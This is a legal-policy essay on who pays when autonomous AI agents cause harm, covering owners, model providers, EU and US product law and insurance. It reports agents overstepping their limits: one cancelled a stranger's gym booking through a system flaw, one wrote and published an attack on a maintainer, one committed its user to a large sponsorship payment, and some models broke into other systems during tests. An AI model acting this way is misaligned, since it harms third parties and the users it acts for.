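In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that an agent often shouldn't be compared to an employee. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared plans, in which people acting together each plan around the other's part and adjust to what the other does. According to Yao, agents give users the impression of this kind of cooperation without the mutual commitments that make it real. On this view, liability should depend on where the agent's actions departed from the plan the user authorised.

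Yao divides interactions into pure tool use, collaboration and autonomous drift. In pure tool use, the human controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. Collaboration includes the typical agent task, in which the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares such an agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, like an employee who abandons a delivery to run a private errand (lawyers call this a "frolic"). The user's vicarious liability then ends, and the developer is liable for a defective design.

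To classify a case, a court would examine the log of prompts and actions that led to the harmful step. It would ask whether a human had set a goal, whether a chain of smaller steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission to take that step, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking. High-risk steps include those that are irreversible or affect third parties.

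Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks that a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment, though a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket power to make contracts would share the fault. Ayres and Balkin are stricter, holding that a person whose agent makes a contract may not object that they did not know what it was doing.

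Applying Yao's questions to the gym case leads to the opposite conclusion from the employee analogy. Bird set a goal, and the agent pursued it by cancelling the place of someone ahead of him. He had not clearly permitted this, and the agent took an irreversible step against a third party without asking. That makes it collaboration by unauthorised means, so Bird would be liable only if he controlled or knowingly approved the method. If the cancellation was a test that came before his request, it looks more like drift, and he would not be vicariously liable at all.

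Yao divides the Rathbun case into stages. The owner's delegation was collaboration, the agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack, and publishing the attack without review raised a question about the system's design. The owner's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Yao also considers a user who tells an agent to send replies autonomously, an instruction close to "you respond, dont ask me". This can increase the user's share of the blame, but Yao does not read it as permission to invent damaging claims about a third party.

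The contractor comparison has a serious weakness, which is that nobody can sue an agent. A client can escape liability for a contractor's methods partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead. Yao would assign liability to the "developer or deployer" who built the system and failed to limit it. That works for a commercial product, but an OpenClaw owner assembles and configures the agent, and so is a deployer as well as a user. On that reading, Yao's framework returns much of the liability to the small owner, though for building a dangerous setup. The framework is a proposal, and no one has yet tested it against court decisions.

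### Computer access and offences that require intent

The gym agent used a gap in a computer system to do something the gym would not have allowed, so someone may have committed a crime. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the access they have. It carries criminal penalties, and victims can also sue, though they usually need losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

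*Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026, is about who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

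The appeals court lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win on its CFAA claim or a similar claim under California law. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court regarded the assistant as a tool. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the user was the person who accessed Amazon. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of such a browser into criminals.

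This was a narrow decision about a preliminary order. The judges said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and defamation, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Neither decision involved a claim against an individual who ran an agent.

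The reasoning still matters to individuals. Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy's article appeared, asks what users' legal position is if Perplexity isn't liable. An OpenClaw agent works similarly to Comet, since the requests come from the owner's computer or rented server and the model provider only returns instructions. By the court's logic, the owner is the one who accesses the site.

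The CFAA offence requires intent as well as access. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not violate the CFAA when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests, partly because no human decided to break in. Law firms cited by Independent Tribune said no court had yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes the intrusion.

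If the CFAA applied to Bird, he would therefore count as having accessed the booking system, and he certainly meant to. Proving that he meant to exceed his access would be much harder. By most accounts he learned of the agent's method only afterwards, then tried to undo the damage and reported the flaw. The missing check also helps him, since Ropes & Gray read earlier decisions as making the CFAA most useful where a clear technical barrier protects the data. The stranger's loss was far below $5,000. An owner who learned of the trick and told the agent to use it again would be in a far worse position. The gym could also have a claim against Bird for breaking its terms, but the stranger was not a party to that contract.

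Rathbun's owner faces little risk under the CFAA, because the agent used its own accounts. Offences such as making threats depend on the speaker's state of mind. The US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must show the speaker had some awareness that the words were threatening. The attack on Shambaugh contained no reported threat of violence, and an owner who never read it would lack that awareness.

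Krook argues that the criminal law has a gap, because an agent with a lawful goal can commit what would be a crime without anyone having a guilty mind. He proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, and reserves offences of intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose in *The Phantom Agent* that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person.

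Ayres and Balkin's objective standards are less convincing for criminal liability than for damages. They argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect human liberty, and that a program has no liberty to protect. But the person who would go to prison is human, and a rule that made ordinary carelessness with an agent a serious crime would threaten that person's liberty.

### Animals and dangerous activities

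Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will harm others. When a careful owner's agent causes harm, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss. The common law has long made exceptions to this rule for some risks that reasonable care cannot eliminate.

The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the injuries it causes. For a dog or other domestic animal, the traditional rule requires the claimant to show that the keeper knew, or had reason to know, that this animal was unusually dangerous. A person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, is also strictly liable. The claimant must show that the activity creates a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it is not in common use.

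*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have developed the comparison with animals. They classify AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They compare a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian, and a high-risk one with a clear owner to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems without an owner are like foxes, which society mostly tolerates. Dangerous systems beyond anyone's control are like wolves, which medieval England set out to eliminate.

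Bird's agent resembles a Pomeranian. Under the traditional dog rule, the message about the booking limit might have given him notice that his agent ignored other people's rules. Rathbun's agent had an owner, but the public could not find them, so in practice it was closer to a fox. Its owner arguably learned of its bad habits only after the attack. Even then, it's unclear what exactly the owner knew to be dangerous, because they kept switching models. Unlike a dog's temperament, an agent's might change from one day to the next when it gets a new model.

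Under current law, neither analogy would help these two victims much. Strict liability for animals and dangerous activities generally covers physical harm, and in these cases nobody was physically hurt and no property was damaged. The use of agents has also become too common to fit easily among abnormally dangerous activities. In the United States, Shambaugh would also face the Supreme Court's holding in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without some fault. A legislature that wanted strict liability for agents would have to specify which harms the rule covered, and probably exclude defamation.

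### The case for strict owner liability

Supporters of such a law can argue that an owner chooses to run an agent, benefits from it, controls what it may do, and holds the evidence of what it did. If all this is true, it seems fairer for the owner to bear the loss than for a stranger who did not choose to run the agent.

The best objection to the argument from choice and benefit is that the owner captures only part of the benefit. Herbosch notes that early use of AI can improve the technology for everyone, and warns that imposing liability too readily on developers and users could hold back that progress. Many owners also don't know how large a risk they are choosing. These are reasons for the public to share some of the cost, perhaps through a compensation fund, but poor reasons to leave all of it with whoever happened to be harmed. Even an owner who cannot judge the risk knows more about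 the agent than a stranger who has never heard of it.

The premise about control faces a stronger objection. Herbosch regards the developer as generally the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, because the developer chooses the training and safeguards and can spread the cost through the price. An owner might have no setting that limits an agent to cancelling the owner's own gym bookings, but can still require it to ask before it cancels anything, or deny it access to the gym account. Private owners of OpenClaw have more control than the customers of a finished product, since they can change the instructions, the model and even the code. The law could also make the owner pay the victim and still let the owner recover some of the money from a developer who was at fault.

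This reply works better for some owners than for others. Rathbun's owner built the setup and turned down chances to review its work. A person who taps "Yes" in a company's app has made far fewer decisions. Herbosch's principle that accountability should follow the ability to make informed choices is a reason to treat the two differently. A sensible strict rule might therefore apply only to people who configure an agent themselves and let it take irreversible actions that affect others without asking first. On the known facts, it would cover both owners in the 2026 cases.

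An opponent of strict liability can say that courts have other ways to deal with missing records. Yao would let a court assume the worst about lost or selective logs, or make the party who controlled them prove its case. If Rathbun's owner were in court, the deletion of the virtual machine might justify such an assumption, although Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be shut down. But many small owners will never have turned on detailed logging, and treating this as concealment would be harsh. A dispute over logs would also cost far more than most claims of this size are worth.

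Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove that the owner was careless, but would still have to prove that this owner's agent caused the harm. The evidence premise is therefore the weakest of the three. It supports a milder reform, which is to make owners prove that they were careful. Owners also don't hold all the evidence. Rathbun's owner, for example, used models from several providers, each of which may hold part of the record.

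## What the makers of the model and the software owe

A small owner did not train the agent's model and usually did not write its software. If a fault in the model or the software caused the harm, its maker may have to pay. The maker usually joins the owner as a defendant rather than replacing them. This helps a stranger harmed by the agent a lot, because a company that sells models normally has a known address and money to pay damages.

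The maker could be the model provider, the developer of the agent software, or whoever wrote an add-on such as a skill. In Europe, what makers owe depends largely on a new law about defective products. American claimants have to rely on older law, which Congress may change.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for the damage their defective products cause. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), from the Austrian business blog digitalhandwerk.rocks. The new Directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the owner's computer or on a provider's servers, and it treats the developer as a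 manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

It is less clear whether skills count as products. The Directive does not treat information as a product, so it excludes e-books and even "the mere source code of software". A skill that consists only of written directions resembles information such as a recipe, while one that includes a working script looks more like software. Courts will have to decide which skills are covered.

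A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so a company selling OpenClaw could not avoid liability just by repeating its maintainer's warning to inexperienced users.

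An owner's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes a stranger. If a model has a dangerous fault and the owner also left the agent unattended, the stranger can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, who may then try to recover part of it from the owner under national law.

Makers of components are liable too. If a company sells an assistant built on another company's defective model, the injured person can claim full compensation from either of them. But with OpenClaw, the owner chooses the model. Under the Directive, a developer does not become responsible for somebody else's component merely by making a connection possible or recommending a brand. The developer of the agent software would therefore not be liable for a fault in Claude, but Anthropic could still be liable for Claude as a product in its own right.

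### Why the gym place would probably not count

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes. Only people, not companies, can claim. The Directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage, so small claims become possible.

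Suppose an owner asks an agent to free up space in a shared family folder, and a fault in the model leads it to delete a cousin's photographs. The cousin could claim the cost of recovering them, but would have no material loss if they could be restored from a backup for free. The Directive does not cover data used even partly for work, so a freelancer who lost client files in the same way would get nothing under it, even if the folder also held holiday pictures.

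The stranger in Melbourne lost a place in a queue, which is neither an injury nor damage to property. A lawyer might argue that the agent destroyed data, since the place was an entry in a database, but the gym used that database for its business, and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The loss was otherwise an inconvenience or, at most, a small financial loss, and the Directive also excludes pure economic loss. The gym case happened in Australia before the Directive applied, but a European who lost a place in 2027 would face the same difficulty. Scott Shambaugh would face a similar one, because damage to a reputation does not count unless it also causes medically recognised psychological harm.

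This is a large gap for agents that mostly book, buy and send messages. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The Directive would not help them recover that money from the agent's maker.

### Evidence and defences

Even under strict liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This could be impossible for an outsider who has never seen the model's training or the agent's records. The Directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

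A second presumption is more important for AI. If the evidence is still too complex after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut either presumption. The disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the case, so a claimant cannot use them to get records from a host or another model provider that is not being sued.

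Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for models that behave in ways their trainers didn't expect. Countries are allowed to drop it, within limits. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft does so, while Germany, Sweden and several others keep the defence.

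### Free software and owners who modify it

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, because the European Parliament and Council did not want to discourage research and innovation. Putting code on a public site such as GitHub does not by itself make the activity commercial. Charging for the software does. So does taking users' personal data in return, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or its compatibility with other programs.

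OpenClaw's volunteer contributors should therefore not be liable for faults in their code. If a company built a commercial service on that code and sold it in Europe, the company, not the volunteers, would be liable for those faults. But when a private owner installs the free version at home, no company has taken on that liability. The only remaining manufacturer is the model provider, which is liable only for faults in the model.

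Software offered for free can still be commercial. A software developer writing on digitalhandwerk.rocks is not certain, but doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption. Models that large companies release for anyone to download may also fall outside it, since giving away a model can serve a business purpose.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Retraining a downloaded model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests might qualify, but writing a SOUL.md file probably would not, because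 OpenClaw's developers expect owners to write one.

The Directive still does not cover a hobbyist who does this for private use, because there is no commercial activity. A small business has less protection. According to Digitalhandwerk.rocks, a firm does not become a manufacturer by using AI internally, as when a tax adviser drafts letters with ChatGPT. That seems right if the firm has left the product unchanged, but it is less certain if the firm builds or reworks its own agent. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, and the first commercial use of such a product can count as putting it into service.

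### Late national laws

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but a correction changed it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. Model providers change their products often, so their older products could soon come under the new rules.

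Member states have to write an EU directive into national law before its rules apply between a claimant and a company, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Until their country's law is in force, people may have to sue under the old rules.

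A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026) describes members of the European Parliament still arguing over it in October 2026.

### Product claims in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. A claimant can allege that a product had a manufacturing flaw, that its design was unreasonably dangerous, or that its maker failed to warn of a risk. The design claim fits agents best, but in many states it requires the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as agent software that asks the owner before it cancels anything.

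Whether software is a product is still unsettled, since the traditional definition covers physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned its ideas or expression. Under that distinction, the gym agent's cancellation command looks like a design issue. A claim over the attack on Shambaugh would be harder because the attack consists of words. Both victims would also face the general American rule that product liability does not cover purely financial losses.

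Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, safeguards or monitoring. Anat Lior of Drexel University was more optimistic that fault could be proved, comparing an AI failure to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. The comparison works less well for an agent whose owner wrote half its instructions, because the owner may be at fault.

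Contract terms push much of the remaining risk onto owners. OpenClaw's licence offers the software "as is", without warranty. OpenAI's terms for individual users have capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. An injured stranger who never agreed to these terms is not bound by them, but an owner who compensates the stranger and then tries to recover the money from the provider probably is. In Europe, the Directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

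### The federal debate

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, has also argued that existing liability law works better than regulation.

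This policy works only if victims have a claim they can win. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Legal experts also doubt that the main anti-hacking law fits an agent acting on its own, because it requires intent. Victims can still sue for negligence, but only if the developer was careless.

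Two proposals in Congress would change this. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This is still a test of care, but Congress would spell out the duty. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Her bill is closer to Bessent's words, which imply that a creator is liable for everything it builds, whether or not it was careless.

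### An agent that switched between three models

MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several providers and later deleted the machine the agent ran on. Suppose the same had happened with the agent that deleted the cousin's photographs. It sent 60% of its requests to provider A's models, 30% to B's and 10% to C's, and nobody can tell which model issued the deletion command. Recovering the photographs costs $10,000. Assume that a provider whose defective model caused the deletion would have to pay.

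A claimant must normally show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Judged by usage alone, A has a 60% chance of being responsible and might have to pay all the damages, although many courts are reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone. If the shares were 45%, 35% and 20%, no provider would pass 50% and the cousin would lose against all three.

California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two men hunting quail with Charles Summers carelessly fired in his direction at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet and, since neither could, held both liable for the whole injury. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

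The rule in *Summers* depended on both hunters having been careless. A provider whose model would never have deleted the photographs is more like a third hunter who kept his gun pointed at the ground. A court would need evidence that all three models were defective before applying the rule. With 200 possible defendants instead of two, the rule would also be very harsh, since each could owe the full damages for harm it almost certainly did not cause.

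The same court faced that situation in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for her cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one made the drug her mother took. The court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it proved it had not made the drug her mother took. Under market-share liability, with usage of the agent as the market, A would owe $6,000, B $3,000 and C $1,000.

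DES was made to a common formula, so a company's share of sales was a fair measure of its share of the harm, but models differ in their training and safeguards. Suppose an expert gives each model the same instructions and folder 100 times. A's model deletes the photographs once, B's ten times, and C's never. Multiplying each model's usage by its deletion rate gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for A and 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 for B. B's share of the total is 0.03 / 0.036, or about 83%.

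| Provider | Share of use | Deletions in 100 tests | Chance it caused the harm | Payment by usage | Payment by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 17% | $6,000 | $1,667 |
| B | 30% | 10 | 83% | $3,000 | $8,333 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 0% | $1,000 | $0 |

If the makers paid according to usage share, A would pay the most, although B's model is ten times as likely to delete the photographs. This would reward B for poor safeguards and charge C for a fault its model does not have. With the test results, the cousin might not need a special rule, because 83% is well above the ordinary standard of proof. B could then owe the full $10,000.

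Such a test requires the agent's instructions and memory, which the owner may have deleted, and a version of each model that the provider may have withdrawn. A model downloaded and run at home leaves no billing records for calculating its share. The models may also have acted together. If A's model wrote a plan into the agent's memory and B's model carried it out three days later, both contributed and neither rule fits. American courts have mostly confined market-share liability to DES, and many states reject it even for DES.

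The Product Liability Directive does not fully solve the problem either. It makes several manufacturers jointly liable when each is liable for the same damage, but here it is hard to show that any of them is liable. A log recording which model made each decision would address this much more easily than a legal theory. The lack of a log also protects the providers more than the owner, because the owner ran the agent whichever model was in use and remains liable for any carelessness in setting it up or supervising it.

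### Should developers pay more?

A developer can correct a fault for every user at once. If a model tends to cancel other people's bookings, its provider can train a new version to ask first. Otherwise, thousands of owners would each have to discover the risk and write their own instruction. Peter Steinberger said that the latest models usually refuse to do what the gym agent did. This is only his impression, but it suggests that providers can reduce this kind of harm. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament quoted by The Next Web, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

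In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks it would be a good outcome if this forced Google to make such errors very rare. He also argues that an agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it. Google both makes and deploys its summaries, so both ideas support holding it liable. When a small owner runs an agent that another company made, the first idea supports holding the maker liable, but the second supports holding the owner liable.

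Developers reply that they cannot foresee every use. Anthropic had no way of knowing about the flaw in the gym's booking software, or that Andrew Bird would connect an agent to it. This is a good reason not to make a provider pay for everything its model does, but a weaker reason for it to pay nothing, because even a provider that has never heard of a particular gym can foresee that agents will encounter badly protected systems.

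The concern that strict liability would discourage open software is harder to answer. A volunteer who gives a program away has no income from it to cover claims and cannot tell who has copied it. Many volunteers would stop publishing, leaving owners with products from a few large companies. Companies might also stop releasing models for download, since they cannot recall a copy or prevent someone from removing its safeguards. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, opposes new liability rules on the broader ground that the EU already has enough regulation in the AI Act.

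The European exemption protects volunteers but disadvantages people harmed by faults in free agent software. Companies that build on the software can be liable instead, but most private OpenClaw owners do not buy from one. A better rule would divide liability by the source of the fault. If a model does the same harmful thing under ordinary instructions from many owners, its provider is best placed to correct it and should pay. If the harm appears only with one owner's instructions or permissions, that owner should pay most of the cost. The Rathbun case would still be hard to classify, because nobody has shown whether another model given the same SOUL.md file would have written the attack.

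## Owners who cannot pay, and the precedent of vehicle insurance

Making an owner liable does not guarantee that the victim receives any money. A court can order a student to pay $100,000, but a student who owns only a laptop and a bicycle cannot pay most of it. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof because they have too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. Whether someone is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. Andrew Bird could presumably have paid for a place in a pilates class, but an agent that wipes a small firm's records can cause a loss larger than many private owners' savings.

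When people cannot pay for the harm they cause, their victims go uncompensated. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people with few assets also have less reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have.

### How a lack of assets affects care

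Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm to a stranger. Its owner can cut the chance to 5% by checking the agent's work, which takes $3,000 worth of time. Checking prevents $5,000 of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so an owner who skipped it would be careless under the Hand test. Assume the owner has no insurance and picks whatever costs less on average.

An owner with $10,000 who does not check has a 10% chance of losing it all, an average cost of $1,000. Under strict liability, checking would cost $3,000 plus a 5% chance of losing the $10,000, or $3,500 on average. Under negligence, an owner who checks owes nothing even if harm occurs, so checking costs $3,000. Both amounts exceed $1,000, so the owner does not check under either rule.

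For an owner with $40,000 to lose, the average cost of not checking rises to $4,000. Checking costs $5,000 under strict liability ($3,000 plus 5% of $40,000) but still $3,000 under negligence, so the owner checks only under negligence.

| Owner's assets | Rule | Average cost without checking | Average cost with checking | Does the owner check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Strict liability | $1,000 | $3,500 | No |
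| $10,000 | Negligence | $1,000 | $3,000 | No |
| $40,000 | Strict liability | $4,000 | $5,000 | No |
| $40,000 | Negligence | $4,000 | $3,000 | Yes |

Let c be the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ the probability of harm without and with it, and y the owner's assets. Under strict liability, the owner takes the precaution only if c < (p₀ − p₁)y, which here means assets above $60,000. Under negligence, the condition is c < p₀y, or assets above $30,000. The threshold is lower because taking care removes all liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

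This complicates the case for making private owners strictly liable. When the owner has only $40,000, strict liability leaves the chance of harm at 10%, and the victim recovers $40,000 of the $100,000 loss. A negligence rule halves the chance of harm, but the victim of a careful owner recovers nothing. The average unpaid loss is $6,000 under strict liability (10% of $60,000) and $5,000 under negligence (5% of $100,000), so victims as a group do slightly better under negligence in this example. They could do worse with other numbers, and the result holds only if courts can tell whether an owner was careful, which is difficult if the logs are gone.

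Shavell's model treats care as effort that does not reduce the owner's assets. MacMinn (*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, 2002) points out that the ranking of the two rules can change when care costs money, but it does not change here. If the owner with $40,000 paid $3,000 in cash for the checking, they would have only $37,000 left to lose, and the average cost of care under strict liability would fall from $5,000 to $4,850, still above $4,000. Real owners also have future wages, which a court can sometimes order an employer to hand over, though American bankruptcy usually cancels debts that arise from negligence.

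Owners with few assets also run agents that they should not run. The owner with $10,000 bears an average cost of $1,000, so an agent that brings in $2,000 looks worthwhile to them even though it imposes $10,000 of expected harm on other people.

### What insurance would change

Liability insurance could pay the victim in full, but owners who cannot cover the harm themselves have the least reason to buy it. A fair premium for an owner who does not check would be $10,000, the full expected harm. For the owner with $10,000 in assets, nine-tenths of that premium would cover losses they would never have borne.

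A law could require owners to buy liability insurance. If the insurer can see whether an owner checks the agent's work, it can charge $5,000 to owners who do and $10,000 to those who do not. Under strict liability, the lower premium and the checking together cost the owner $8,000, which is less than the $10,000 premium for not checking, so the owner has a reason to check. The owner also has to count the whole expected harm when deciding whether the agent is worth running.

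If the insurer cannot see what owners do, compulsory insurance can make things worse, because everyone pays the same premium however careful they are. The $40,000 owner, who would have checked under a negligence rule without insurance, now has no reason to. Economists call this loss of care moral hazard. Shavell mentions that the Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently because it feared this effect.

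Insurers can usually confirm that a customer has installed a safety device, but find it much harder to observe how the customer behaves. An insurer could check that an agent's sandbox is on, because software can report this, but would find it much harder to check whether the owner reads drafts before the agent publishes them. For example, an insurer would have struggled to learn that MJ Rathbun's owner usually told the agent to reply without asking.

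Shavell considers other remedies, including direct safety rules, criminal penalties and requiring anyone who wants to carry on the activity to have a minimum level of assets. Some companies could meet that requirement by posting a bond. Another remedy is to extend liability to someone who has money and some control over the person who causes the harm. Legislatures and courts did this with cars long before anyone analysed it mathematically.

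### Liability for other people's driving

Under section 388 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, the owner of a vehicle is liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with the owner's permission. Permission can be implied, and courts presume the driver had it unless the owner produces substantial evidence to the contrary. A parent who lends their car to a teenager with no money is therefore liable if the teenager drives negligently, which gives the parent a reason to be careful about lending it.

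Florida's courts reached a similar result without a statute. Since 1920 they have treated the car as a "dangerous instrumentality", so an owner who entrusts it to someone else is liable for that person's negligence, even if the owner chose them carefully. The legislature later limited what an individual who lends a car can owe to $100,000 for each injured person, $300,000 for each accident and $50,000 for property. If the driver has less than $500,000 of insurance, the owner can owe up to another $500,000 for economic losses such as medical bills.

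Both rules require a negligent driver, so they are an awkward model for AI agents, which cannot be negligent. They fit best when an owner lends the agent to a friend who gives it a careless instruction.

Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a car's keeper liable for death, injury and property damage that arise from its operation, even if the driver was not negligent. The only exceptions are for unauthorised use and force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. In exchange, section 12 caps the keeper's liability for a single accident at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. The caps double when an automated driving function causes the harm. If the keeper was at fault, the caps do not apply, and the victim can sue for the full loss under the ordinary law of negligence.

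A cap makes strict liability easier to insure because the insurer knows the most it can owe. A cap would also make liability for agents easier to insure, but the amounts for cars are no guide to where to set it. Those amounts reflect the cost of caring for badly injured people, whereas agents mostly cause financial loss and damage to reputations. Section 7 covers such harm only when it follows from an injury or damage to property.

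Businesses that own many vehicles have resisted owner liability. In 2005 the US Congress passed the Graves Amendment, under which a firm that rents or leases vehicles is not liable for a customer's crash merely because it owns the vehicle. The firm is still liable for its own negligence, for example if it rents out a car with bad brakes, and it must meet state insurance requirements. The amendment overrode New York's and Florida's owner-liability rules for rental cars. Somebody hit by a customer with no savings may therefore recover only the minimum insurance, which in New York is $25,000 for one injured person.

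Model providers and hosts could ask for the same protection as car rental firms. The comparison is fair for a host that only rents out a server, but less so for a model provider, which has much more influence over what an agent does than a rental firm has over a customer's driving.

### Compulsory insurance and the people it misses

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927. According to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025), 49 states and the District of Columbia now require drivers to have liability insurance, and New Hampshire requires them to prove that they can pay.

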